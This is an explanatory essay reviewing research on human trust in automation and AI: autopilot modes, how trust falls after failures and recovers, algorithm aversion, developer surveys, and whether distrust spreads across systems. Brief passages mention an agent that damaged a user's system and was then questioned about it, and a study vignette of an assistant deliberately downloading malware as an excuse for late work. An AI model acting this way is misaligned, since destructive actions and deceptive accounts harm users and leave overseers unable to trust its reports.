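The rules for switching are also much harder to learn than an autopilot's. The MD-88 entered altitude capture when it came near a selected altitude. Pilots can check how near they are on the altimeter, but no instrument shows users how close a question is to being "complex" enough for a reasoning model or "dual-use" enough for a classifier. The rules may also change. OpenAI continually trained its router on data such as when users switched models, and Anthropic updated its biology classifier two months after the launch, so users may have to relearn the rules as they do after a model update.

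Even a perfect display of modes would leave much of a language model's behaviour unexplained, because different wording, an earlier message or a new version can change its answer without changing the mode. A label can show that the fast model counted the letters in "blueberry", but not whether it will count the letters in the next word correctly. BlueCruise falls somewhere between an autopilot and a language model. Its limits don't appear on a list of modes, but engineers can measure them at different speeds and in different lighting conditions, and tell drivers the results.

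Agents also differ from cockpits in their commands and instruments. A cockpit button has a defined effect in each mode, even if the pilot is mistaken about which mode is active, whereas the effect of typing "freeze" depends on how the model responds. An altimeter measures height independently of the autopilot, so the pilot can use it to catch the autopilot's mistakes. Lemkin asked the agent about the damage, and Anthropic read what Mythos 5 had written about its surroundings, so both were relying on text from the same system that had gone wrong. The closest equivalent to an altimeter for an agent is a record that the agent does not write, such as a log of its commands or a list of available backups.

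## How fast does trust fall after a failure, and how slowly does it return?

Trust usually drops immediately after a failure and recovers over many successes. In some experiments, it had not recovered by the end. But people can trust a system less and still use it as much as before, so a researcher who measures only use may miss the drop.

### Four measures of trust

Researchers either ask people how much they trust a system or infer it from their behaviour. Under the definitions used here, only ratings measure trust, while the other three common methods measure reliance.

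| Measure | What the person does | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives a number for their trust | How they understand the scale |
| Taking over | Switches from automatic to manual control | Confidence in their own skill, and how busy they are |
| Following advice | Accepts or rejects the system's answer | Whether they would have given the same answer anyway |
| Money | Bets on the system's answers or pays for them | How much they mind losing |

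People's trust ratings often match their behaviour. In a process-control experiment by Muir and Moray (1996), operators used automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, so people with high trust may miss faults that would have lowered their trust.

Trust ratings and behavior disagree when something other than trust decides what people do. Someone may rate a navigation app highly and still ignore its shortcut on the way to the airport because they can't risk missing the flight. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers, similarly distinguishes trusting an AI aid in general from relying on it when the outcome is especially uncertain.

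Guo and Yang (2020) point out in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* that most studies have participants rate their trust only once, usually at the end. Two people can give the same final rating even though one person's trust has been rising and the other's falling. Asking after every trial would show the difference, but it is hardly practical with a pilot during an emergency.

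### Faults in a simulated plant

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published one of the founding experiments on how trust changes from trial to trial. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They did 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days. On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately. Trust dropped when the fault occurred and recovered over later trials.

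Lee and Moray then looked for a formula to predict trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial, how well the plant was performing, and whether a fault had occurred. Raeth and Reising (1998) report in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* that going back more than one trial did not improve the formula's fit.

A fault affects operators' trust for more than one trial, though less each time, because the previous trial's trust already reflects everything that happened before it. If, for example, 80% of a loss of trust carries over from each trial to the next, about half of the loss is left after three trials (0.8³ = 0.51) and about a tenth after ten.

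A simulated plant is also a calm place to work. Raeth and Reising, who wanted to use the formula in US Air Force cockpits, gave it a longer memory because they thought danger and different types of pilot required one. They based this on their reading of earlier research, not on new data on pilots.

### People who abandon a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people give up on machines too easily. The paper uses "algorithm aversion" to mean the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm.

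In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. Their task was to predict each applicant's percentile rank among their classmates from test scores, work experience, interview quality and other details. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results. Another group made 15 forecasts themselves, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

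Choosing the model was worth $1.78 on average, and choosing oneself was worth $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. They also rated it lower, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 |
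| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model make errors significantly lowered participants' confidence in it, but seeing their own errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Participants gave these ratings after making their choice and may have been justifying it, which weakens the evidence.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect in three further studies. In the largest, 1,036 people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. The model's average error was about 4 places and people's was about 8, but those who had seen the model's forecasts were still less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In another study, the effect appeared even when participants chose between the model and a stranger, so pride in their own forecasts cannot fully explain it.

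Across five studies, 610 of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts (82%) saw the model outperform the human. Even these participants chose the model less often than those who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four studies with that comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

People's choices also didn't match their ratings. Most of those who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that they had no preference.

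Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point to the many people who rely on algorithms for directions, films and investments. This is compatible with the previous finding, because participants who had not seen the model's errors were more confident in it than in themselves. People may start out favourable to an algorithm and lose confidence as they watch it work.

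These studies don't show how long the aversion lasts, because each participant chose only once. They also don't test a sudden failure after a run of successes, because participants saw errors from the beginning. The model's forecasts of student rankings missed by about 23 percentiles on average.

### A formula for loss and recovery

Guo and Yang offer a simple account of why recovery takes longer than loss. They represent a person's trust by two numbers, α for good experience and β for bad:

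`trust = α / (α + β)`

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α. Each failure adds another fixed amount, w_f, to β. (Formally, trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the fraction is its average.)

Suppose α is 8 and β is 2, so trust is 0.80. A success adds 1 and a failure adds 4. These weights are invented for the example. One failure raises β to 6, and trust drops to 8/14, or 0.57. It then returns like this:

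| Successes after the failure | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 16 | 6 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 20 | 6 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |

It takes sixteen successes to undo one failure, and the last four add only about a third as much trust as the first four. The number of successes needed is:

`(w_f / w_s) × (α / β)`, using the values of α and β before the failure

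Recovery therefore takes longer for a system that people trusted more. At a trust of 0.95, α is 19 times β, so undoing a failure of the same weight takes 76 successes. Long experience makes the fall smaller but does not shorten the recovery. If α were 80 and β were 20, the same failure would lower trust only from 0.80 to 0.77, but recovery would still take 16 successes.

Over a long period, trust settles at a level that depends on the system's reliability, r:

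`trust = (r × w_s) / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)`

If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 4, trust in a system that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.69. For trust to settle at 0.80, the system would have to succeed about 94% of the time.

Guo and Yang tested the formula on 39 people who each did 100 trials with simulated drones. The drones looked for threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after every trial. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did. Guo and Yang published the fitted weights only as distributions, so there is no standard ratio to replace the 4 to 1 used here.

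The formula predicted trust fairly well. When it was given a person's first ten ratings and one in every ten after that, its typical error was 0.072 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's formula. Guo and Yang think this is partly because a failure matters less in their formula as experience accumulates, as it did for most participants.

Some people did not follow this pattern. A few people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four people almost always reported very low trust, however well the drones did. An average curve of loss and recovery can hide both groups.

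The formula also assumes that the system's ability stays constant, that every result is plainly a success or a failure, and that the user learns the result immediately. An AI assistant may meet none of these conditions. If someone uses it for both algebra and counting objects, the formula would need at least a separate α and β for each task.

### When is a large fall reasonable?

A failure can reasonably lower trust more than a success raises it. With α = 8 and β = 2 again, but a weight of 1 for both successes and failures, a success raises trust from 0.80 to 0.82 and a failure lowers it to 0.73. The failure has four times the effect because someone who already expects success learns little from one more. With equal weights, the formula is Bayes' rule for a system with a fixed success rate, so the larger reaction to failure is not a bias.

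A big fall in trust is also reasonable when people have little evidence. In the example, the person's experience is equivalent to ten trials, and the failure lowers trust by 7 percentage points. After the equivalent of a hundred trials, the same failure would lower it by less than one point.

Users can even have good reasons to give failures extra weight. A user who catches only one error in four should assume she has missed about three others for each one she catches. She should also give more weight to a failure right after an update, because most of her experience was with a different version.

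A loss of trust becomes a bias when it is larger than the evidence supports, or when it leads people to choose a worse alternative. Participants in the admissions study had good reason to lose confidence in a model that missed by 23 percentiles, but they were wrong to switch to their own forecasts, which missed by 27.

Bias is harder to diagnose from ratings, because a trust rating of 0.69 doesn't have to mean that the person expects 69% of answers to be right. If someone's trust in a 90% reliable system settles at 0.69, it isn't necessarily too low.

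People can also react too little. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. They were estimating a percentage, whereas participants in the admissions study were choosing between two forecasters. Someone may well revise an estimate too cautiously and still abandon a system too soon, if a small loss of confidence is enough to change their choice.

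### Five confident errors

AI assistants often give wrong answers without any sign of doubt. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured how a short run of such answers affects trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence percentage from what appeared to be an AI system. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they had won or lost. The researchers had invented the questions, so participants could not know the answers or look them up.

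The system was really a script. Normally, 70% of its answers were right, and it stated a confidence of 45% to 85% for right answers and 20% to 55% for wrong ones, so its confidence was a useful guide. For one group, it answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly, each with a stated confidence of 70% or more. The remaining 45 questions were normal again.

Other groups saw one, three, seven or nine confident errors, and a control group saw none:

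| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | $1.88 |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | $1.58 |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | $1.47 |
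| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | $1.18 |

After five errors, participants bet about a fifth less than the control group and earned about a quarter less. A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. More than five errors reduced earnings but did not lower bets further. Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

In the last 20 questions, people who had seen five errors were nearly as good as the control group at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they had apparently learned to read the confidence figures again. But their bets had not risen at all. Guo and Yang's formula would predict a clear rise in trust over that many questions if people counted each accurate confidence figure as a success. Either trust recovers more slowly after a run of confident errors than the formula suggests, or people still feared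 losing money after their trust had returned.

The caution cost participants money. A correct answer won as much as a wrong one lost, so someone who is right 90% of the time gains an average of 8 cents per question by always betting 10 cents, but only about 4 by betting 5.3. By this standard, the control group also bet too little. But participants could not know that the confident errors were over, and having just seen five in a row, they had some reason to keep their bets low.

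Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the effect of five errors as long-term, but by this they mean 45 questions, in sessions that averaged less than seven minutes. They suggest that longer gaps between uses might dampen strong trust or mistrust, as with someone who uses a search engine only occasionally. Their participants also gained or lost money immediately after every answer, whereas an AI's mistake outside the study may have no consequences for the user, or serious ones much later.

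### What software developers report

Surveys of programmers cover years rather than minutes. Until 2025, Stack Overflow's annual survey seemed to show trust in AI tools falling while use rose. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that almost-correct code frustrated developers, and that most spent more time fixing it than they had expected.

The latest edition, from October 2026, breaks this pattern, at least on paper. According to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. But the answers on offer had changed:

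| How far respondents trusted AI output in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI output under some condition. A developer who checks every line because she expects mistakes could have reported distrust in 2025 and trust "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind. So the two figures can't show whether trust rose.

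Respondents' general attitude to AI tools gives a better comparison, and it changed little between 2025 and 2026. The share with a favourable view rose from 59.7% to 62%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 20.4% to 21.5%. The big change came between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, according to Stack Overflow, 72% were favourable and only 6.4% unfavourable.

Use probably did keep growing. In a smaller survey in April 2026, 59% of respondents used AI agents, compared with 31% in the 2025 survey. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) adds that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. Exact comparison with earlier years is also difficult here because, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains, the survey question changed in 2026 from AI tools in the "development process"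 to AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work.

The sample is also changing. Stack Overflow recruits volunteers mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, and many people now take simple questions to an AI instead of the site. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports over 49,000 responses, and the number fell to 30,903 in 2026. If the developers who rely most on AI are the ones who have stopped visiting, the survey will underestimate both AI use and trust in AI.

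Even a perfect sample would not show that failures caused the fall in trust up to 2025, because the survey does not follow the same people from year to year. Suppose 60 developers use AI tools and 30 of them trust the tools. The next year, employers make 20 sceptical colleagues use the tools too, and only 2 of those 20 trust them. The share of users who trust the tools has dropped from 50% to 40%, although no individual developer trusts them less than before.

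Other surveys confirm that many developers use tools they distrust. Among 1,095 developers who answered a 2025 survey about Solidity, a programming language for blockchain applications, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 33% did both. But frequent users seem somewhat more trusting. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users. Practice may build trust, or people who trust the tools may use them more.

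The tasks developers give AI suggest that they rely on it more when mistakes are easy to catch and would do little harm. In its 2026 survey, Stack Overflow found that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% let it deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

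## Which failures cost the most trust, and does the loss spread?

Failures that look absurd tend to lower people's opinion of a system more than other failures do, but they don't reliably make people use it less. Guo and Yang's formula gives every failure the same weight. Under human projection, people judge AI by what humans find easy or hard, so a failure at an easy task lowers trust more than one at a hard task. If they do, a jagged system will lose more trust than a uniformly mediocre one that makes as many mistakes. It may also lower trust in other systems if people think they are all alike.

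### Easy mistakes and strange answers

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 with an automated aid that helped people detect targets. The aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. Those who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and did worse overall. In a second experiment, an aid that erred on both easy and difficult trials had similar effects, relative to one that erred only on difficult trials. It mattered little whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

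An easy mistake may cost more trust partly because people are more likely to notice it. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people 30 sentences from product descriptions, each with the label "jacket" or "laptop", and asked whether the label was right. Ten sentences were easy, such as "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too". Ten were difficult, and ten were practically impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". In three groups of 45 people, 8 of the 30 labels were wrong, and all 8 mistakes were on sentences of one kind:

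| Sentences with the wrong labels | True accuracy | Accuracy as people estimated it | Labels people agreed with | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 66% | 64% | 5.29 |
| Difficult | 73% | 73% | 79% | 5.49 |
| Impossible | 73% | 78% | 86% | 5.87 |

The labels seemed least accurate to the people who saw mistakes on easy sentences, and they caught nearly every mistake. In the other groups, people accepted on average at least 3.8 of the 8 wrong labels on difficult sentences and at least 4.7 of the 8 on impossible ones, partly because some agreed whenever they were in doubt.

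These figures don't suggest that people gave an easy mistake extra weight once they noticed it. In the easy group, the average estimate was 2 points above the share of labels that people agreed with, while in the other two groups it was 6 and 8 points below. The ratings of the easy and difficult groups did not differ significantly. Participants didn't know whether a person or a program had chosen the labels, so this was not a reaction to AI in particular. A system that fails only at hard tasks may therefore keep people's trust because they miss its mistakes.

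Dreyfuss and Raux got around this problem by comparing failures that parents had rated as equally useless. They used Dewey, a chatbot on the ParentData website that gives advice on pregnancy and children and sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy and the chatbot explains where in the car to install it, the answer is a failure, but a person might have misunderstood the question in the same way. Recommending a brand of baby food would be a much stranger failure.

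Dreyfuss and Raux picked pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same question in different words and received equally useless answers, one of them far more reasonable than the other. They then showed current and expecting parents one side of each pair:

| | Reasonable failures | Unreasonable failures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parents | 451 | 454 |
| Chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
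| Used the chatbot afterwards | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust fell 75% more among parents who saw the unreasonable failures, and their estimates of the chatbot's performance fell 80% more. The figures for later use come from about 15 and 6 people, so a few parents could have changed that result. The difference in which link parents chose is more reliable, and it shows that unreasonable failures can affect behaviour as well as opinions.

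It is less clear that the parents overreacted, because in the experiment they saw Dewey's failures rather than its usual answers. Dreyfuss and Raux consider a strange answer poor evidence that Dewey is a bad chatbot, since most of its answers were highly useful. But someone who knows nothing else about a chatbot could reasonably think that an answer about baby food shows a deeper misunderstanding than one about installing the seat.

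### Easy errors with money at stake

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found no clear difference in use of an AI tool between people who saw it make errors on easy tasks and people who saw it make errors on hard ones. They had expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more. They showed 577 American adults ten of the tool's attempts to draw diagrams, which ranged from three connected boxes in a row to seven with a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

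Participants then bid to use the tool on eight new diagrams. They would write the prompt themselves and earn 50 cents if the tool drew the right diagram. For each diagram, the computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Because the bid didn't affect the price, it made sense to bid exactly what they thought using the tool was worth. Someone who expected a 60% chance of success, for example, should have bid 30 cents.

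More errors did lower the bids, though not by much:

| Errors in ten attempts | Value of a chance if the tool kept succeeding at that rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45¢ | 27¢ |
| 3 | 35¢ | 24¢ |
| 5 | 25¢ | 21¢ |

The value of a chance fell by 20 cents from the top row to the bottom, while bids fell by only 6 cents. Bids may have been low overall because participants doubted their own prompts, but that doubt doesn't easily explain why bids changed so little with the number of errors.

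People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25. The difference, closer to 1 cent before rounding, was not statistically significant, but the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. Within its margin of error, easy errors could have lowered bids by about 3 cents more than hard ones, roughly the effect of two additional errors. Anthis and colleagues also tested whether easy errors were at least as bad as two more hard ones, with mixed results. That test allowed a margin of 5 cents, nearly the whole effect of going from one error to five, so even a clear pass would have been weak evidence.

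People's stated views of AI did change slightly. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the experiment, and the change in their ratings was 0.09 points less favourable when the errors had been on easy diagrams. This difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, but would not have been in a two-sided test. The statements were about AI in general, so errors on easy diagrams may have slightly hurt AI's reputation without changing what people would pay for this tool.

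Easy errors did lower bids among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. In this group, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. They also bid 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely and saw the same five easy errors. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory search through dozens of comparisons. They corrected for the number of comparisons, but another experiment should confirm the result before anyone relies on it. People who follow AI may have already heard about chatbots that miscount letters, so an easy error may no longer surprise them.

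### Odd patterns and unclear ones

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing between alignment and clarity, both of which a surprising failure can upset. Alignment is how well the pattern of a tool's abilities fits what the user expected, and clarity is how sure the user is about what the tool can and can't do. Alignment makes clarity easier, because a user whose expectations are right needs only a few examples to confirm them. But a user can also be clear about what a tool can do when its abilities aren't aligned with human ability.

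Odd failures need not reduce trust if people can predict them. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly but cannot understand a sentence, which would be a bizarre combination in a person. Nobody distrusts it for this, because everyone knows what it can do. An AI tool that fails at simple diagrams but succeeds at complex ones is odd too, but a user who has noticed the pattern can draw the simple ones by hand. The car-wash failure is also odd, and it is worse because it gives the programmer little idea which question will go wrong next.

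The diagram experiment made both patterns unusually clear. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, either from easiest to hardest or the reverse, then got a summary that included the percentage of errors. They could hardly overlook the errors on hard diagrams, whereas people in the experiment with jackets and laptops did overlook errors on hard tasks. Anthis and colleagues therefore mainly tested whether people mind an odd pattern they can see. In everyday use of AI, being unable to see a pattern may bother people much more.

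Anthis and colleagues propose to test this by tying errors to something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label, or by making them random. They expect unclear errors to reduce use more than odd ones. Bansal and colleagues' factory game offers some support, since players coped well with the AI's failures once they had worked out the pattern. But Bansal and colleagues did not compare an odd pattern with one that looked natural.

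### Pilots who keep their trust

Automation surprises airline pilots quite often, but most say the latest surprise did not lower their trust. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. Fewer than one in ten surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex flight modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

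In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Sidney Dekker used the same survey to compare two theories. The complacency theory, from Parasuraman and Manzey, holds that people check automation less and less while it works well. They trust it too much and miss signs of trouble until it fails, and even one failure may lower their trust considerably. The sense-making theory, from Rankin, Woltjer and Field, holds that people constantly fit what they see into their current understanding of the situation. When something no longer fits, they are surprised and look for a better explanation. Their trust need not fall, because they may decide that they misunderstood the situation, not that the machine is unreliable.

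One pilot in the survey described a surprise of this kind. If the crew enters a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft may turn back towards the start of the approach. The pilot knew exactly why this happened but was still briefly surprised. Such an event gives pilots little reason to trust the autopilot less.

De Boer and Dekker compared the theories on three questions, using the 180 pilots who described a surprise:

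| Question | Complacency theory | Sense-making theory | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does trust fall? | It may fall considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a loss in the upper half of the scale |
| Who notices the problem? | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | 89% noticed it themselves |
| What causes the surprise? | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% blamed a system malfunction |

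De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sense-making theory fits better on all three. The answers about trust contradict the idea that a surprise normally causes a large loss. Pilots may even have overstated their loss of trust, since the question began with the statement that surprises can make automation seem less trustworthy. But 41% did report losing some trust, and the complacency theory predicts only that a large loss may follow. The sense-making theory is compatible with almost any answer.

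The statistical test adds nothing to this comparison. It showed that the pilots' answers were not spread evenly over the six points of the scale (30 pilots on each). The test would have given the same result if every answer had been reversed, so that 106 pilots reported the greatest possible loss of trust.

The other two questions are weak evidence as well. The survey asked pilots to remember the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and people who exclaim this have usually noticed the problem themselves. In the safety reports that Trippe and Mauro examined, air traffic controllers often noticed a deviation before the crew did. When pilots gave "system malfunction" as the cause, de Boer and Dekker treated the answer as a sign that they had misunderstood a working system. That may often be true, because such systems rarely break, but the pilots themselves reported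 a malfunction.

The paper's percentages also seem to have different denominators. The paper gives 12% for surprises caused by too much trust and 19% for those caused by lack of knowledge. But 38 pilots named too much trust, which is 21% of the 180 surprises and 12% of the 315 causes pilots listed. If the 19% is a share of surprises, as the 63% is, then pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

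Laboratory evidence gives the complacency theory more support. In a study by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, people supervised a simulated process with an aid that identified faults. The aid's failures changed their trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did. But these participants were new to the aid, whereas half of the Dutch pilots had at least 7,500 flight hours. One more surprise should matter less to people with long experience, as it does in Guo and Yang's formula.

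Pilots may also have forgotten brief losses of trust, such as one that lasted a week, because with three surprises a year, the latest could have happened months earlier. But if each surprise caused even a small permanent loss, pilots would have little trust left after twenty years, so either most surprises barely reduce their trust or it recovers.

The survey is therefore good evidence that trained people can cope with frequent surprises, but it may not apply to chatbot users. Pilots learn how the automation works, most of their surprises end harmlessly, and they often have a colleague to help explain what happened. They also can't choose to fly a modern airliner without automation, and people who have to use a system may play down their doubts about it. A parent who gets a useless answer from a chatbot has had no training in how it works and can read an article instead.

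### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things under different conditions:

| Study | Outcome | Stakes | Could people learn the pattern? | Did surprising failures do more damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madhavan and colleagues | Trust, agreement with the aid and performance | Success in a laboratory task | Perhaps, from how hard each trial was | Yes |
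| Papenmeier and colleagues | Estimated accuracy and a rating | None | With difficulty, as nobody told them the right answers | Yes for estimates, but mostly because people noticed more mistakes |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | Trust, choice of link and later use | A source of advice for their own family | Hardly, from a few strange answers | Yes |
| Anthis and colleagues | Bids and opinions of AI | Up to 50 cents a task | Easily | Not clearly for bids, slightly for opinions |
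| De Boer and Dekker | Remembered change in trust | Flight safety, though most events were harmless | Often, because modes follow fixed rules | No comparison with other failures |

The parents' choices suggest that surprising failures affect what people do as well as what they say. So do the target-detection experiments, in which people disagreed more with the aid. Surprising failures may do most damage when people can't tell what else might go wrong. Someone bidding on diagrams knew which ones the tool had failed at, while a parent who saw the answer about baby food didn't know what else it might get wrong. But no experiment has varied this directly, and the studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is still a guess.

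The choices on offer may matter too. Parents had to pick between the chatbot and articles, so a small loss of trust could change their decision. In the bidding experiment, people could lower their bid by a cent or two and still have a good chance of using the tool. A product may therefore lose more users after a failure when a good alternative is easy to reach, even if the drop in trust is no larger.

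### Does distrust spread to other systems?

A failure can lower trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, give the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust stops trusting only the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also starts to doubt the car's other automated systems. When an AI's capability is uneven, users need component-specific trust, with each kind of task treated as a component.

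In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice tested whether people trust automated aids individually or as a single system. Participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. An unreliable aid lowered people's trust in the reliable one next to it, as Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*

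Later experiments found the same effect with four gauges and with eight, where a single aid was right only 70% of the time. People therefore judged the aids together even when the bad one was a smaller part of the system than in the two-gauge setup, where it was half. In the experiment with eight gauges, false alarms spread distrust more than missed faults did, possibly because false alarms interrupt people.

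Rice and colleagues then asked people to imagine failures in everyday situations. In one scenario, oxygen masks dropped from an airliner's ceiling by mistake. In another, a rental car's low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Participants trusted the failed device much less than people who read about an uneventful trip did. They also had somewhat less trust in the plane's autopilot and landing gear, or in the car's brakes and power steering. Those who felt most negative about automation failures lost the most trust in these other devices.

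This may be rational, since a rental company that leaves a warning light broken may also neglect the brakes. The gauge experiments are better evidence of a mistake, because one aid's errors did not make the other less reliable. The people in the scenarios only said how much trust they had, and might have driven the car anyway.

People also carry distrust from one AI system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. The carry-over in Biswas and colleagues' own experiment was narrower, between tasks done by a single AI.

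In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) compared how people generalize from algorithmic and human failures. In one of their 13 studies, people read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. A group with a background in technology showed a similar gap, and in another study people who knew more about AI generalized as much as those who knew less.

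Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more alike than human workers. They tested this by telling some participants that each state used different contractors and that the algorithms had very little in common:

| What participants read | Expected errors by another algorithm (1–7) | Expected errors by another person (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the report of a failure | 5.28 | 4.39 |
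| The report, and that the algorithms or people differed greatly | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The extra information removed most of the gap, and the rest was not significant. This result also helps answer the objection that, since everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, people might have expected more errors from algorithms all along. A general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after people read a few sentences about contractors.

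The gap also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. This result is harder to interpret because participants may have expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

This kind of distrust could keep people from getting help they need. Participants who read that an algorithm had failed in another state said they were less likely to apply for disability or family benefits that an algorithm would calculate than those who read about a person in both roles. The applications were hypothetical, though, and someone who urgently needs money might apply regardless.

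People do not always generalize more from machines than from other people. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had participants read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for late work. When the story was about an unnamed chatbot or human assistant, people judged other chatbots or human assistants more harshly too, and the two effects did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, where the assistant had a name and participants judged all AIs or all humans, the harsher judgement spread only to AIs. The study measured moral judgements, and people may generalize differently from an honest mistake. It is also much harder to think worse of all humans, a group that includes oneself, than of all human assistants.

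How far distrust should spread depends on what the systems share. Two state agencies that hired different contractors may have little in common, but many AI products run on the same few models. If a model's flaw makes one product fail, others built on that model may fail in the same way. Even models from different companies can share a weakness. Most models got Wunderlich's car-wash question wrong, so someone who had seen one chatbot recommend walking had good reason to doubt the others' answers to it, but much less reason to doubt their arithmetic.

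## Do apologies, explanations and promises restore trust?

Apologies, explanations and promises usually restore only a little trust. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan pooled 22 experiments with 3,763 participants, comparing robots that tried to repair trust after a failure with robots that did not. Trying to repair trust had a statistically significant effect, and apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

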